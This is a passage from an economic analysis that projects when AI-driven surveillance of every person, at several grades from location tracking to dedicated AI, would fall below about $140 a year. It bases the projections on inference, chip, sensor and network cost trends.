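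At the dedicated-AI grade, inference makes up more than 98 percent of the bill, so falling inference costs would help most there. But if every person must have a whole chip, better software makes each chip more capable without reducing the number of chips needed. The cost would then fall no faster than the price of computing hardware. Even if the chip were free, the electricity to run one H100-equivalent would cost about $1,300 a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than nine times the threshold.

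### What could slow the fall

Models may eventually be unable to shrink further. Epoch AI's analysis, which put the trend at very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year, suggests that a model probably needs some minimum number of parameters to do the job. The chip counts already assume a model with 3 billion active parameters, which has less room to shrink than the large models whose prices fell so quickly. Extending a steep trend for fifteen years can also produce large errors, as it did in Villasenor's storage forecast, which was too low by a factor of more than a thousand.

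For the cheaper grades, though, little depends on the trend continuing. If inference never got any cheaper, the sampled-image grade would still cost $90.

List prices can also overstate or understate the cost of inference. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article asked how much of the decline came from investors subsidizing AI companies' losses. If the subsidies were large, prices could rise again when they ended. The estimate that Anthropic's revenue was three to five times its computing cost suggests that at least one leading company does not serve its customers at a loss, although it also has to pay for research and training.

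Another reader pointed out that the price of an answer leaves out retries, checking and the person who approves the result, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly. The equivalent costs in a surveillance system are for reviewing alarms and sending officers. They come to only $2 per person in the middle estimate, but that depends on false alarms staying at one per person per month.

Operators may also spend the savings on closer monitoring. This has happened with AI in general. Gundlach and colleagues found that reaching a given benchmark score became cheaper, but the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year because newer models are larger and reason for longer.

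A surveillance operator would have a reason to spend its savings on better models rather than more pictures. Using a model ten times as large would add nothing to the network bill, while taking ten times as many pictures of the same size would add about $140 per person because the sensors would have to upload them. If inference became five times cheaper each year, the $13 now spent on a 3-billion-parameter model would, in a little over two years, pay for the capability of today's 100-billion-parameter model on every picture. The bill would stay at about $90, but the system would extract much more information from each picture. This makes forecasts of falling budgets less reliable, but it does not make monitoring less affordable.

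Demand from other users could keep chip rents high. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, its spending would reach the $106 billion a year needed to rent chips for the sampled-image grade before the middle of 2027. Better software also makes each chip more valuable to these other users. If software cut the number of chips an operator needed by two thirds, but rents rose by 30 percent as they did in early 2026, the operator's costs would fall by 57 percent instead of 67.

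Scarcity affects the cost of both inference and everything else. Epoch AI found that the main limits on AI chip production in 2025 were fast memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and processors into one unit. Demand for memory has also raised the price of phones. If everything except inference became 5 percent more expensive each year, the cost of the sampled-image grade would rise above $140 in 2039, however cheap its AI models had become to run.

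### Cheaper sensors and networks

Sensors and networks could also get cheaper, though probably much more slowly than AI. Roodman and Bye compare the price of AI with the prices of earlier technologies. Their comparisons imply that lithium batteries became about 13 percent cheaper each year, and electricity about 5 percent cheaper each year in the century before 1973. Hard disks have become about 6 percent cheaper each year since 2011. These are success stories, so 5 to 10 percent a year is a reasonable range for how fast the rest of a surveillance system could get cheaper.

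AI and robots might speed this up by doing installation and repairs. That would help most with fixed cameras, since labor makes up more than half of their lifetime cost. If robots cut the cost of installation and maintenance visits by 90%, a fixed camera would cost about $22 a year instead of $50. Ten cameras per person would still cost $220 a year, not counting the cost of sending and interpreting the video. Worn cameras would save less, because people put them on themselves. Robots might also build phones and mobile masts more cheaply, but no robot workforce large enough to do this exists, and building the first robots would also take chips, memory and batteries.

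Running inference on the phone is the most promising way for cheaper inference to lower other costs. At the full-video grade, sending the video costs $207 per person, more than half the total. If the phone interpreted the video and sent only a text log and a few clips, the network would cost little more than the $10 basic connection, and the total would drop to about $65, plus the cost of a better phone. A $150 phone would raise the total to around $90.

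Battery life currently prevents phones from running the small model and its encoder once a second. A phone as efficient as a data-center chip would need about 7 watts to do so. If algorithms cut the computing required to a third each year, as they have for text, the power needed would fall to about 0.25 watts in three years, which a phone could supply. The encoder may not improve that quickly, and a $54 phone has too little memory for the model.

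Epoch AI found that open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less on several tests. This shows that smaller models soon match the abilities of larger ones, but not that they could run on a phone, which uses far less power than a graphics card.

### When each grade falls below $140

The table gives the first year in which each system would cost less than $140 per person, in 2026 dollars. The calculations start from the middle estimates and assume that inference costs fall fivefold each year, which is near the slower end of the measured rates for the cheapest adequate model. Each column uses a different rate of decline for all other costs.

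| System | Cost in 2026 | Other costs stay flat | Other costs fall 5% a year | Other costs fall 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | $26 | Already below | Already below | Already below |
| Audio | $35 | Already below | Already below | Already below |
| Sampled-image, rented chips | $90 | Already below | Already below | Already below |
| Sampled-image, list prices | $392 | 2028 | 2027 | 2027 |
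| Full-video, filtered in the camera | $133 | Already below | Already below | Already below |
| Full-video, unfiltered | $399 | Never | 2039 | 2033 |
| Full-video, ten fixed cameras per person | $850 | Never | 2058 | 2042 |
| Bostrom's tag, with four video streams | $1,400 | Never | 2062 | 2044 |
| Dedicated-AI, the work of one present-day chip | $17,800 | Never | 2039 | 2033 |

The filtered system's cost is only $7 below the threshold, and that figure depends on surveillance cameras saving as much as Zhang and colleagues' smart glasses did.

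How fast inference gets cheaper hardly matters for the systems that send unfiltered video. All six dates for these systems stay the same whether inference costs fall fivefold, thirteenfold (Roodman and Bye) or 40 percent a year (Zhu), because inference becomes a minor cost long before the cameras and networks are cheap enough.

The price of uploading data matters far more. At 1 cent per gigabyte instead of 5, the cost of unfiltered full video from worn cameras would fall below $140 in 2027, even if only inference became cheaper. If phone networks keep carrying 16 percent more data each year for the same revenue, the price per gigabyte will fall by about 14 percent a year, enough to bring full video below the threshold in 2033.

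The dedicated-AI grade reaches the threshold in the same years as full video only if the operator accepts a fixed amount of computing per person and shares chips among people. If each person had a whole H100-equivalent, it would not reach the threshold until about 2041, even with other costs falling 10 percent a year. Meeting that date would require fifteen more years of progress in both the price and the energy efficiency of chips.

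Economic growth would make some of these dates earlier, because Bostrom's figure represents 1 percent of world GDP, now $152 per person at market exchange rates. If output per person grew 2 percent a year and other costs fell 5 percent a year, the cost of unfiltered full video would fall below 1 percent of GDP in 2034 instead of 2039. With the same growth and other costs falling 10 percent a year, this would happen in 2031 instead of 2033.
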